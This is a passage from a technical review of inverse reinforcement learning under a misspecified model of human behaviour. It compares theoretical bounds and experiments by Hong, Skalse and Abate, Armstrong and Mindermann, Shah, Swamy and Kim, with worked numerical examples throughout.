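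Hong and colleagues don't expect a real person to behave this way. They designed the quirk around an action that was already in the data, and a number just outside the interval gets no boost. The error in this example would also mostly disappear with more data. Nearly all of the person's other choices follow the ordinary model, so with unlimited choices the learner's estimate would settle within about a thousandth of the true θ.

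### When the reward error shrinks with the model error

Their good news needs an extra condition. If the behavioural model is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, then on average over possible data sets

(learned θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) · KL.

The KL divergence in this formula is a milder measure than the earlier one because it averages over the states the person visits and compares the model with the person only at the person's true reward.

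The model is strongly log-concave if the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter θ, bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The likelihood of the data then has one peak and falls quickly on both sides. Hong and colleagues require the person's real policy, as well as the model, to be strongly log-concave.

With unlimited data, the learner's estimate maximizes the average log-likelihood, so the true reward can be far from the estimate only if it fits much worse. The loss of fit is at most the KL divergence, which is small when the model is nearly right. The curvature c converts this limit on the loss of fit into the bound on distance. This argument needs only the learner's model to be log-concave. It is also safer than the published proof, which drops a term by assuming it can't be negative, even though it is negative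 in the delayed prize example.

The theorem does not cover estimation error. Hong and colleagues define the true reward as the one that best explains the same data the learner sees, under the person's real policy. A learner with a perfect model of the person therefore has zero error by definition, even with only three demonstrations.

The delayed prize illustrates the bound. Suppose the learner limits the prize's value to between 0 and 8 and assumes a discount factor of 0.71, when the person's is 0.7. The KL divergence is 0.00043 and c is 0.0149, so the squared error is at most 0.058 and the error at most 0.24. The learner estimates the value at 3.83 instead of 4, an error of 0.17, so the bound is useful in this case.

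For the original learner, which assumed a discount factor of 0.9, the KL divergence is 0.243 and the curvature c is only 0.0042. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 10.8, more than the full 8-unit range, while the actual error is 2.12. The curvature is lower because a learner that assumes little discounting predicts that people will almost always wait for a valuable prize, whether it is worth 7 or 8.

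A designer can't easily check the bound, because the KL divergence has to be measured at the true reward, which nobody knows. The designer can observe how well the model fits at the learner's own estimate, but in the prize example that fit is perfect under either false discount factor.

### When log-concavity fails

Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with an intuition about preferences. As the reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive shouldn't become more attractive again. For example, if somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will never make them choose vanilla.

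They found a simple case where this fails, although it sounds harmless. A person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. This can happen if two routes both start with a step up, and one leads to a reward of θ and the other to 10 − θ. If the alternative is worth 6, moving up is the best action when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

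With β = 1, a person who moves up 90 per cent of the time could have a θ of 1.8 or 8.2, and the likelihood has equally high peaks at these two values. In a larger problem, the person's other choices would make one peak slightly higher, but a slight error in the model could then make the other peak higher and move the estimate of θ by 6.4 units.

Routes that share their first step are common, so this case is less contrived than the example of the person who especially likes 0.99. Hong and colleagues do not settle how often log-concavity holds in real problems, but they report that it holds for many of the natural biases in their experiments. They also warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could infer a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

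### A bound that is too loose to use

The bound still needs a figure for the KL divergence, and Hong and colleagues derive one for particular mistakes. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, they show that

KL ≤ 2 · A · R · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where A is the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85, this comes to 26.7.

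That bound is too loose to be useful. A model that treats all four actions as equally likely, and so contains no information about the person, never has a KL divergence above log 4, or 1.39. The bound for a fairly good model is 19 times that. It falls below 1.39 only if the person's discount factor is within 0.0018 of the assumed 0.9. For the delayed prize, the bound is 107, while the actual divergence is 0.243.

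Their bound for wrong dynamics is similar. It equals 2·A·R/(1 − γ)² times the largest total error in the transition probabilities for any action. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that total error must be below 0.0017 for the bound to guarantee a better result than guesswork.

These formulas show that as the assumed discount factor or dynamics approach the real ones, the divergence shrinks towards zero at least in proportion to the mistake. Together with the theorem, this means that under log-concavity a small enough mistake does little harm, but a designer can't tell from the formulas whether 0.05 is small enough.

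### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues therefore tested how the error behaves under more natural biases. The first experiment used three grids of eight by four squares with walls, patches of lava, a goal worth 3 units and a waypoint worth 1. The waypoint was easier to reach, but anyone who stopped there had to stay. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, and it considered 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues calculated the person's behaviour exactly instead of sampling it, so there was no estimation error.

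One simulated person underestimated how often moves go wrong and headed for the goal too readily. Another discounted future rewards too heavily and preferred the waypoint. For both, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the KL divergence, and a small divergence always came with a small error. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, for example, the same mistake about the dynamics caused a larger error than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more.

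The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 recorded actions. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others were still learning the game. The results had the same pattern.

Ten real people then played a simplified version. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players' pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then mixed this policy with a nearly perfect player's to make the learner's behavioural model. As the human share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign of a sudden failure when the model was close to the true policy. They got the same result when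 they kept the nearly perfect player as the model and varied the human share of the demonstrator's policy instead.

These results make sudden failures look unlikely in simple problems, but the test with human players was an easy one. It mixed in more of the true policy, which always reduces the KL divergence, but researchers don't have the true policy in practice. A better model of human behaviour might correct one bias and leave others, and the remaining errors could point in a different direction. The learner also had to estimate only one unknown number in every experiment.

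### Two ways to measure an error in the reward

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a reward by squared distance. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large when two reward functions rank policies in the same order, and tiny when they rank them in opposite orders. They propose the STARC distance instead, which depends on how the rewards rank policies.

Two changes to a reward function never affect this ranking in a given environment. One is potential shaping, which moves credit between earlier and later steps. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. To calculate the STARC distance between two reward functions, one first replaces each with the shortest version that these changes can produce, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. One then scales both versions to length 1. The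 distance is half the length of the difference between them.

If a person repeatedly chooses among three options and nothing else changes, this means subtracting the average of the three values from each one and then scaling the results. The table compares the two measures for some pairs of rewards.

| One reward | The other reward | Squared distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 20, 10 | 1,134 | 0 |
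| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.0008 | 1 |

A small STARC distance also limits the harm from acting on the wrong reward, because the person can then lose only a small share of the difference between their best and worst possible results. When the distance is large, there are always policies that lose a large share. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that any other measure with both properties must agree with the STARC distance up to constant factors.

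Hong and colleagues admit that their measure is crude, but they chose it because nobody knows in advance where a learned reward will be used. The STARC distance applies to one environment and one discount factor at a time, so a distance of zero doesn't guarantee that a reward will transfer.

### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns each reward into a policy. One such function describes how the person really chooses, and another is the learner's assumption about how they choose. The learner receives the person's whole policy, as if it had unlimited data, and outputs some reward that would produce this policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to the person's way of choosing if every reward the learner could output lies within a distance ε of the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

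The definition also requires that the learner get within ε when its model is exactly right, and that the person never produce a policy that is impossible under the model. The first condition alone excludes the assumption that people always act optimally, at least for small ε, because many different rewards make the same actions optimal.

Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model is robust to an error in the assumed behaviour exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is at most ε away from their real one. Villin and colleagues' bound for slightly mistaken experts covers such people.

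*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) had already shown that a wrong temperature parameter is harmless by this standard. If a person's β is 1 and the learner assumes 2, the learner infers rewards half as large as the real ones, which rank every policy the same way. In the delayed prize example, the same mistake changed the estimate from 4 to 3.46, but only because the learner had fixed the immediate reward at 1 and so couldn't halve that too.

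The Boltzmann model tolerates much more if the learner needs only to find the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that the person then only has to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 to somebody who picks them 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will rank the last two in the wrong order but still identify the best one. The maximum causal entropy model tolerates a wrong weight on its bonus for randomness just as the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β.

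### Why a tiny error in the discount factor defeats the guarantee

Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a learner with a nearly correct discount factor isn't guaranteed to find a reward that ranks policies similarly to the true one. For any two different discount factors, however close, the guarantee fails for every ε below 0.5, in any environment where actions make a difference. This applies to all three standard behavioural models, and to any other model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. In 2023 they had proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor can't guarantee a reward with exactly the right best policies, but they thought a nearly correct one would probably lead to a similar ranking.

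They explain the proof with an environment of three states, which has the same structure as the café example. There, staying in was worth 1 unit to the person and going was worth 2, at a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose the learner now assumes 0.51. It knows β and the value of staying in, so it can infer from the person's choices that

walk + 0.51 · drink = 2.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this. A walk worth −0.04 and a drink worth 4 is close to the true values of 0 and 4. But the learner could just as well infer a walk worth −100 and a drink worth 200, since −100 + 102 = 2. At the person's real discount factor, going to the café is then worth −100 + 100 = 0, which is less than the value of staying in. The learned reward therefore ranks the two options in the wrong order, and its STARC distance from the true reward is 1, the largest possible.

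This can't happen with the correct discount factor, because every pair that fits the person's choices then ranks going higher than staying in. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the discount factor is wrong, because shaping that cancels exactly at a discount factor of 0.51 leaves a remainder at 0.5.

The remainder here is 0.01 times the value of the drink, so the order is reversed only if the learner values the drink at more than 100. If the learner assumed 0.6 instead of 0.51, a drink worth more than 10 would be enough. For a person with a clear preference, a smaller mistake therefore does the same harm only when the rewards are more extreme. The theorem covers both cases equally because it allows rewards of any size. If the learner only considered rewards between −8 and 8, no error below 0.125 in the discount factor could reverse this person's choice.

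The theorem also doesn't describe what a particular algorithm will do. Suppose the learner always picks the pair of rewards that fits the behaviour and has the smallest sum of squares. It then assigns 1.59 to the walk and 0.81 to the drink, so at the person's real discount factor going is worth 1.99 instead of 2. This rule comes within half a per cent of the right value for going, whatever the person's true rewards are, but it still wouldn't show whether the person goes for the sake of the walk or the drink.

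Metelli and colleagues found that small errors in the dynamics have small effects if rewards can depend on the action. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's work because the two use different tests. Metelli and colleagues check whether each reward in the true set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, while Skalse and Abate check whether every reward in the learner's set is close to the one true reward. In the café example, the learner's set includes a nearly correct pair, but the data give the learner no reason to choose it.

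### Slightly wrong dynamics

A corresponding theorem covers mistakes about what actions do. If the learner's dynamics differ at all from the real ones, even for one action in one state, the guarantee again fails for every ε below 0.5. This time the learner can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action.

In Skalse and Abate's example, a person walks on a slippery grid. When they try to go right, they move right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move towards the right, including the diagonal ones, and −1 for any move towards the left. Another gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Under both, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down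 earns 0. The person therefore behaves the same way on the slippery grid whichever reward function they have.

On dry ground, every move goes where the person intends, and the first reward function favours going right while the second favours going left. A learner that observes the person on slippery ground but assumes the ground is dry cannot infer a reward function close to both.

Here too, a small mistake does much harm only if the rewards are extreme. If an action has two outcomes and the learner assumes they are equally likely when their probabilities are 51% and 49%, the rewards for the two outcomes must differ by 100 units for the mistake to change the action's expected value by 1 unit.

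### People who are nearly indifferent

A third theorem covers small changes to the person's policy from any cause, such as a quirk that the model leaves out or a finite sample that slightly misrepresents how the person acts. Skalse and Abate prove that if small changes in reward lead to small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model, then no limit on the size of the policy change can guarantee a STARC distance below 1.

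The proof uses rewards that are close to zero. With β = 1, somebody who values one option 0.01 units above another picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, while somebody with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. A shift of half a percentage point in that rate makes one person look like the other. Even with a perfect model, a learner would need about 150,000 choices to tell the first person from somebody who is indifferent.

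Skalse and Abate show that excluding very small rewards by setting a minimum length doesn't prevent this. In the café example, with a discount factor of 0.5, staying in worth 1 and the walk worth −3, going is worth 1.01 if the drink is worth 8.02 and 0.99 if it is worth 7.98. The individual rewards are large but almost cancel, so the person is again nearly indifferent. A minimum applied to what remains after removing the effect of shaping would exclude both cases, but the proof doesn't cover that restriction.

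How much these mistakes matter depends on why the person's choices are so even. If the person hardly cares which option they get, the wrong one leaves them 0.01 units worse off. The STARC distance is still 1, because it measures losses relative to what is at stake for that person. But someone who cares a hundred times as much and has a β of 0.01 would make exactly the same choices, and the mistake would leave them a whole unit worse off. The learner can't tell these people apart, so it can't assume the error is unimportant.

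### Where the two lines of theory conflict

The theorems don't contradict each other, because log-concavity rules out the rewards that the proof about discount factors relies on. If potential shaping can turn one reward in the learner's family into another, the likelihood is flat between them, so the curvature c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound is infinite. The learner in the café example is in this position, since it has to find the values of both the walk and the drink. The learner in the delayed prize example has only one unknown, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could do only limited damage.

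Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and leave strong log-concavity largely unexamined. Both objections are fair, and Hong and colleagues themselves list both as limitations.

Hong and colleagues also require the condition to hold in every state separately, which makes it stricter than it looks. If a state offers two actions and the learner has two unknown weights to find, some change in the weights leaves the choice probability unchanged, so the condition fails. The argument for the unlimited-data case requires the curvature only on average over the states the person visits, which is easier to satisfy. But experiments with one unknown number can't show how often this weaker requirement holds when there are many unknowns.

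Skalse and Abate's result has the opposite weakness. It considers the worst case over a very wide set of rewards, so a single bad pair of rewards defeats the guarantee even if the learner would do well for almost all others. They acknowledge this and suggest either restricting the rewards to a set that contains the true one but none of the bad pairs, or requiring a good result only with high probability, given some knowledge of which rewards are likely.

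Neither remedy is easy. A restriction can exclude the true reward, as it did for the robot whose list of features omitted the person. It can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. In Skalse and Abate's example, a learner only considers rewards for a single transition, so an error in the discount factor does no harm, but only because the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

The same division exists outside reward learning. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, who showed that two similar models can lead a Bayesian learner to opposite conclusions. Sprungk showed in 2020 that Bayesian learning is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

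The two groups disagree about what to expect in practice. Hong and colleagues take their results as a reason to keep improving models of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate call theirs a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want, and in their long article they suggest that misspecification could be impossible to overcome in practice if slight errors in the model cause large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues' view seems more reasonable for a learner with a short list of features and data that reveal the weight of each one. Skalse and Abate's warning applies more strongly to a learner that can assign any reward to any transition, has seen a person in only one environment, and has no good rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

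Data from different environments can move a learner from the second position towards the first. Suppose the learner in the café example still assumes a discount factor of 0.51, but also observes the person when the café is shut half the time. Going is then worth 1 to the person, which gives the learner a second equation, walk + 0.255 · drink = 1. The only solution to both equations is a walk worth 0 and a drink worth 3.92. The extreme pair of −100 and 200 no longer fits, and the small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward.

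As before, a small error does much damage only if the environments differ enough. Suppose the learner now has the right discount factor but is off by one percentage point about how often the café is shut in the second environment. If it believes 50 per cent and the truth is 51, it values the drink at 4.08 instead of 4. If it believes 5 per cent and the truth is 6, it values the drink at 4.8, an error ten times as large. Unlike sampling noise, which grew by about the same factor in the earlier version of this example, this error doesn't shrink with more data.

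## Learning how people choose instead of assuming it

A learner can leave part of its behavioural model open and infer that part from the person's choices, along with the reward. In the delayed prize example, the learner went wrong because it took the discount factor to be 0.9. Suppose it treats the discount factor as a second unknown, and also sees the person choose when the same prize is only one step away. The person then waits 86 per cent of the time, and the choices at the two delays show that

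γ·θ = 2.8 and γ³·θ = 1.372.

The only solution with a positive discount factor is γ = 0.7 and θ = 4, which is correct. Having to estimate the discount factor too makes the estimate of the prize's value less precise. With 200 choices, half at each delay, its standard error is 0.68, compared with 0.34 for a learner that knows the discount factor, so matching that learner's precision takes about four times as many choices.

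This learner still assumes that each step of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. Suppose the person instead divides a prize's value by one plus the delay, so that a prize worth 4 is worth 2 after one step and 1 after three. This is a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. The learner can fit both sets of choices perfectly with a discount factor of 0.71 and a prize worth 2.83. Choices at a third delay would reveal the mistake, and a more flexible behavioural model could correct it, but that model would need even more data.

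### One behaviour, several explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that assumes nothing about how people choose. The learner knows a person's complete policy, so there is no estimation error. It has to split this policy into a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into the policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases.

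Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with a person's behavior. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. If the person in the café example always goes to the café, the four explanations in the table fit that behavior equally well.

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | What a helpful assistant would do |
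|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | The drink | Bring the drink |
| Takes the worst option | To avoid the drink | Keep the drink away |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever they want | Nothing | Anything |
| Takes whatever is rewarded immediately | To do exactly what they already do | Leave them alone |

Observing the person in more environments doesn't help here, although it resolved the ambiguity about the walk and the drink. Even if the café is shut half the time, someone who wants the drink and chooses well acts exactly like someone who hates it and chooses as badly as possible.

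An assistant that can't rule out any reward also can't limit its losses much. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, some reward makes it lose at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose an assistant chooses once between two options, each worth between −1 and 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. Flipping a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no other rule has a better worst case.

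### Why simplicity doesn't select the right one

Some of these explanations seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple ones doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. If a planner and reward explain the policy, applying the planner to the reward generates it. That takes only a short instruction, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The fixed-routine explanation is barely longer than that, because it consists of the policy's own program, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere. The explanation in the table's last row is about as short, and so is its reverse, in which the person dislikes doing what they do and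 always takes the action they like least.

This shows that the contrived explanations are among the simplest. Simplicity misleads the learner only if the reasonable explanation is also noticeably longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the reasonable explanation is 1,000 bits longer than the fixed routine, the odds against it are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and further observations can't change them because both predict the same behaviour.

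One of the argument's two premises is that the programming language is reasonable, with short instructions for things such as "ignore the reward". But somebody could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, and researchers have no agreed way to exclude such languages.

The other premise, that the reasonable explanation really is longer, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with three arguments:

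- A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- What counts as a bias depends partly on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to some well-known puzzles about risk.
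- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way of deriving people's wants from their behaviour and haven't found one.

These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but so is the policy. If people's brains combine wants with a way of planning, the shortest program for the policy might contain the reasonable explanation. The fixed routine would then be slightly longer, because it has to include that program plus an instruction. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the odds are about a million to 1 in favour of the reasonable explanation.

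The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one could always replace these with a list of every event and a "law" that reads out the list. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Preference learning does differ from physics in how the explanation is used, though. Someone who only wants predictions can use the list just as well, but an assistant discards the planner and acts on the reward alone, so it depends on the split between planner and reward being right.

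The result about reversed rewards is harder to avoid because it doesn't rely on the conjecture. Whatever the reasonable explanation is, negating both its planner and its reward gives another explanation that predicts the same behaviour. In most programming languages, "take the smallest" takes no more code than "take the largest". Even if the reversal adds 3 bits, the odds are only 8 to 1 in favour of the right sign, and they come from a convention of the language rather than from anything the person did.

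Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the fixed routine remains among the simplest explanations even if the measure also counts running time, because its planner doesn't use the reward. Penalising complexity only in the reward favours a reward of zero.

### How much extra help the learner needs

People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few of these assumptions would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

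Some of the assumptions can be very weak. In the Boltzmann model, a person who always tries to do badly has a negative β, so requiring β to be positive excludes the reversed reward. But this doesn't exclude every contrived explanation, and a designer who rules out the rest one at a time may end up writing most of the behavioural model by hand.

One suggestion is to look at how a person reaches a decision. For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. The calculations behind the call differ in the two cases, so inspecting them would reveal her motive if she were a computer program with clearly labelled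 variables. With a human brain, somebody would first have to work out what the "variables" mean.

### Learning biases with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few broad assumptions are enough in practice. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An algorithm that attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues wanted an algorithm that learns what kind of mistake a person makes.

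Their learner represents the planner as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action in each square. Its layers approximate the repeated Bellman update, but training can change how they do so, for instance to reflect a person who underestimates the chance of slipping. The planner is differentiable, meaning the learner can calculate how a small change in any input or setting would affect the output. The learner can therefore adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together to make the predicted actions match the real ones.

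Both versions of the method assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Each then adds a further assumption:

- The known-reward version assumes that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The near-optimal version assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

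Shah and colleagues tested these on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. They simulated an optimal person and five biased ones: two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two people who were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where their moves would lead. They also simulated a noisy version of each, which followed the Boltzmann formula. The score is the reward that a perfect planner earns by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over the six people in each group.

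| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75 | 85 |
| Learned planner, known-reward version | 87 | 92 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal version | 87 | 86 |
| Exact calculation that assumes an optimal person | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But for people whose choices had no random noise, it did no better than a network that assumed they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that such people usually reach the best square even if they take a poor route, so assuming they are optimal is enough to identify that square.

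The last row shows why Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. For the optimal person, the exact calculation scored 98.1, while the learned planners scored 86.9 and 88.5. (The main text gives 86.2 for the near-optimal version, but the appendix lists that score for a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn.) They conclude that the network only approximates planning, and that its inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their table supports this for people without noise, but for noisy people the exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner, so a slightly wrong exact model is better than a learned one only when its errors are harmless.

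When Shah and colleagues dropped the near-optimal version's extra assumption by leaving out the initial training on optimal behaviour, the learner predicted the optimal person's actions on new grids better than before, getting 72 per cent right instead of 64. But a planner that maximised the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum possible reward. The network had presumably encoded rewards in a way that worked with its own planner but not with one that tries to maximise them. This is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and anyone choosing between the two versions by their predictions would have picked the one with the useless rewards.

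The experiment also used a very large amount of data. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for a grid with at least 98 open squares, so the data covered the person's actions in at least 784,000 situations. The known-reward version also had the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. Researchers can get such data from real people by assigning them goals, as Bobu and colleagues did when they calibrated their robot's response to pushes, but only on a much smaller scale. People may also plan differently when the goal is their own. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that even their shared assumption is strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

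### Predicting people without inferring what they want

A robot that only has to act around people could predict their behaviour directly, without having to separate their planner from their reward. In a simulated driving task, *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction) by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared this approach with one that assumes people maximise a reward.

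A robot car is in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. A human driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it merges into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. To plan this, the robot has to anticipate that its merging will change what the human does.

The reward-based robot modelled the human as maximising a weighted sum of features, such as making progress, staying in lane and keeping away from other cars, and learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The black-box robot used a neural network to predict the human's actions from recent movements and the robot's own plan. Both began with data from a human driving alone. A third, model-free robot learned what to do by trial and error, without predicting the human's actions.

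When the simulated human behaved as the reward-based robot assumed, that robot earned the highest reward even before it had any data on how the human reacts to other cars. It improved quickly with recordings of the human near a car that drove at constant speed. The black-box robot did not improve with any number of the same recordings. The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more data and never came close to the reward-based robot's performance.

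The recordings contained only mild reactions, because nobody had merged in front of the human. The reward-based robot could extrapolate from them, since a driver who wants to avoid collisions will react more strongly to a closer car. The black-box robot had no such assumption built in. Letting it collect its own data didn't help, because it predicted that the human wouldn't make room, so it never tried to merge and never got data on how the human would react. It caught up only when Swamy and colleagues added data from a robot that already followed the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the reward-based robot.

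They then changed the human in eight ways that broke the reward-based robot's assumptions. For example, the human had blind spots, planned one step ahead instead of five, panicked when a car came close, or tried to stay ahead of the robot. The reward-based robot still did better at first in every case. The black-box robot caught up in most cases but did not overtake it, even with a lot of data.

This was partly because the reward-based robot expected the aggressive human to slow down more than they did, so merging looked like a good idea. With correct predictions, the robot would have stayed behind, because it planned only a few steps ahead and merging brought more reward only over the whole drive. The prediction error compensated for the robot's short planning horizon, much as the two errors in the delayed prize example partly cancelled after twenty choices.

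Swamy and colleagues don't expect this luck to hold in general, and they think a black-box robot with enough suitable data would usually win. In an earlier version of the task, the robot approached from behind and wanted the human to move out of its lane. Almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan, so the task couldn't distinguish the methods.

When Swamy and colleagues trained both robots on the original human and tested them on the altered ones, the reward-based robot also did better with the aggressive human and with several of the slower or less attentive ones. These results support assuming that people maximise something, but only as a way to predict them from little data. The researchers scored the robot's own reward, so the experiments don't show whether the weights it learned matched what the human cared about.

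### Limiting people's mistakes instead of modelling them

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a cap on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, without describing how people make mistakes. The learner keeps all feasible rewards, meaning those under which every demonstrator stays within their cap.

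The rewards for all states and actions must be at least zero and add up to 1, so that the caps are comparable. Suppose people repeatedly choose among three options with true rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ann always picks the second option, so she falls short of the best result by 0.3. Ben picks the first option 70 per cent of the time and the third otherwise, so he earns 0.45 on average and falls short by 0.15. If these shortfalls are also their caps, rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are impossible, because Ben would fall short by 0.35, which exceeds his cap of 0.15.

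Neither Ann nor Ben is optimal. The learner doesn't need to know why they choose as they do, but it does need caps that are high enough. If Ann's cap were 0.2, the true reward would not be feasible, and more data would not change that. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the caps never exclude a true reward. They acknowledge that the caps may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with high values and lowering them gradually while checking the results.

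Under this assumption, adding a demonstrator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new person's cap is below α/m, where α is the share of their time spent on state-action pairs that nobody has demonstrated and m is the number of pairs already demonstrated. For example, if 100 pairs have been demonstrated and the new person spends a fifth of their time on other pairs, a cap below 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks. The set can also shrink when the cap is at or above α/m.

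Kim and colleagues also bound what they call the gap: the most that the truly optimal policy could fall short under any feasible reward. They give two guarantees:

- The gap is at most the distance between the optimal policy and some mixture of the demonstrators' policies, plus the same mixture of their caps. Distance here means the total difference in how often the policies visit each state and take each action there.
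- The gap is at most δ if, for every reward that would make it larger, some demonstrator's cap rules that reward out in a particular way. This doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, only that together they expose every seriously wrong reward.

A small gap does not guarantee that a machine acting on a feasible reward will do well by the true reward. In the example, rewards of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 are feasible, because when all options are worth nearly the same, no choice can fall far short of the best. These rewards contribute only 0.03 to the gap, since under them the truly best option falls only 0.03 short of the third. But a machine that acted on them would pick the third option and lose 0.5 in true reward. As long as every cap is above zero, the feasible set contains nearly flat rewards that rank the options in any order, including the reverse of the true order.

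Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule for choosing one reward from the set. It picks the reward under which the demonstrators do best on average relative to a baseline policy known to be worse. If the baseline in the example chooses at random, the rule selects rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three options. This correctly rejects the third option but doesn't distinguish between the first two. The choice depends on assuming that the demonstrators are better than the baseline, which is a mild normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

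The method did well in two tests with simulated demonstrators. The first used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise took the ordinary route. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
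| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL assigns high rewards to whatever people do often, so if twenty people each overlook nineteen portals, it will assign low rewards to using them. The feasible-set method could combine what each person knew.

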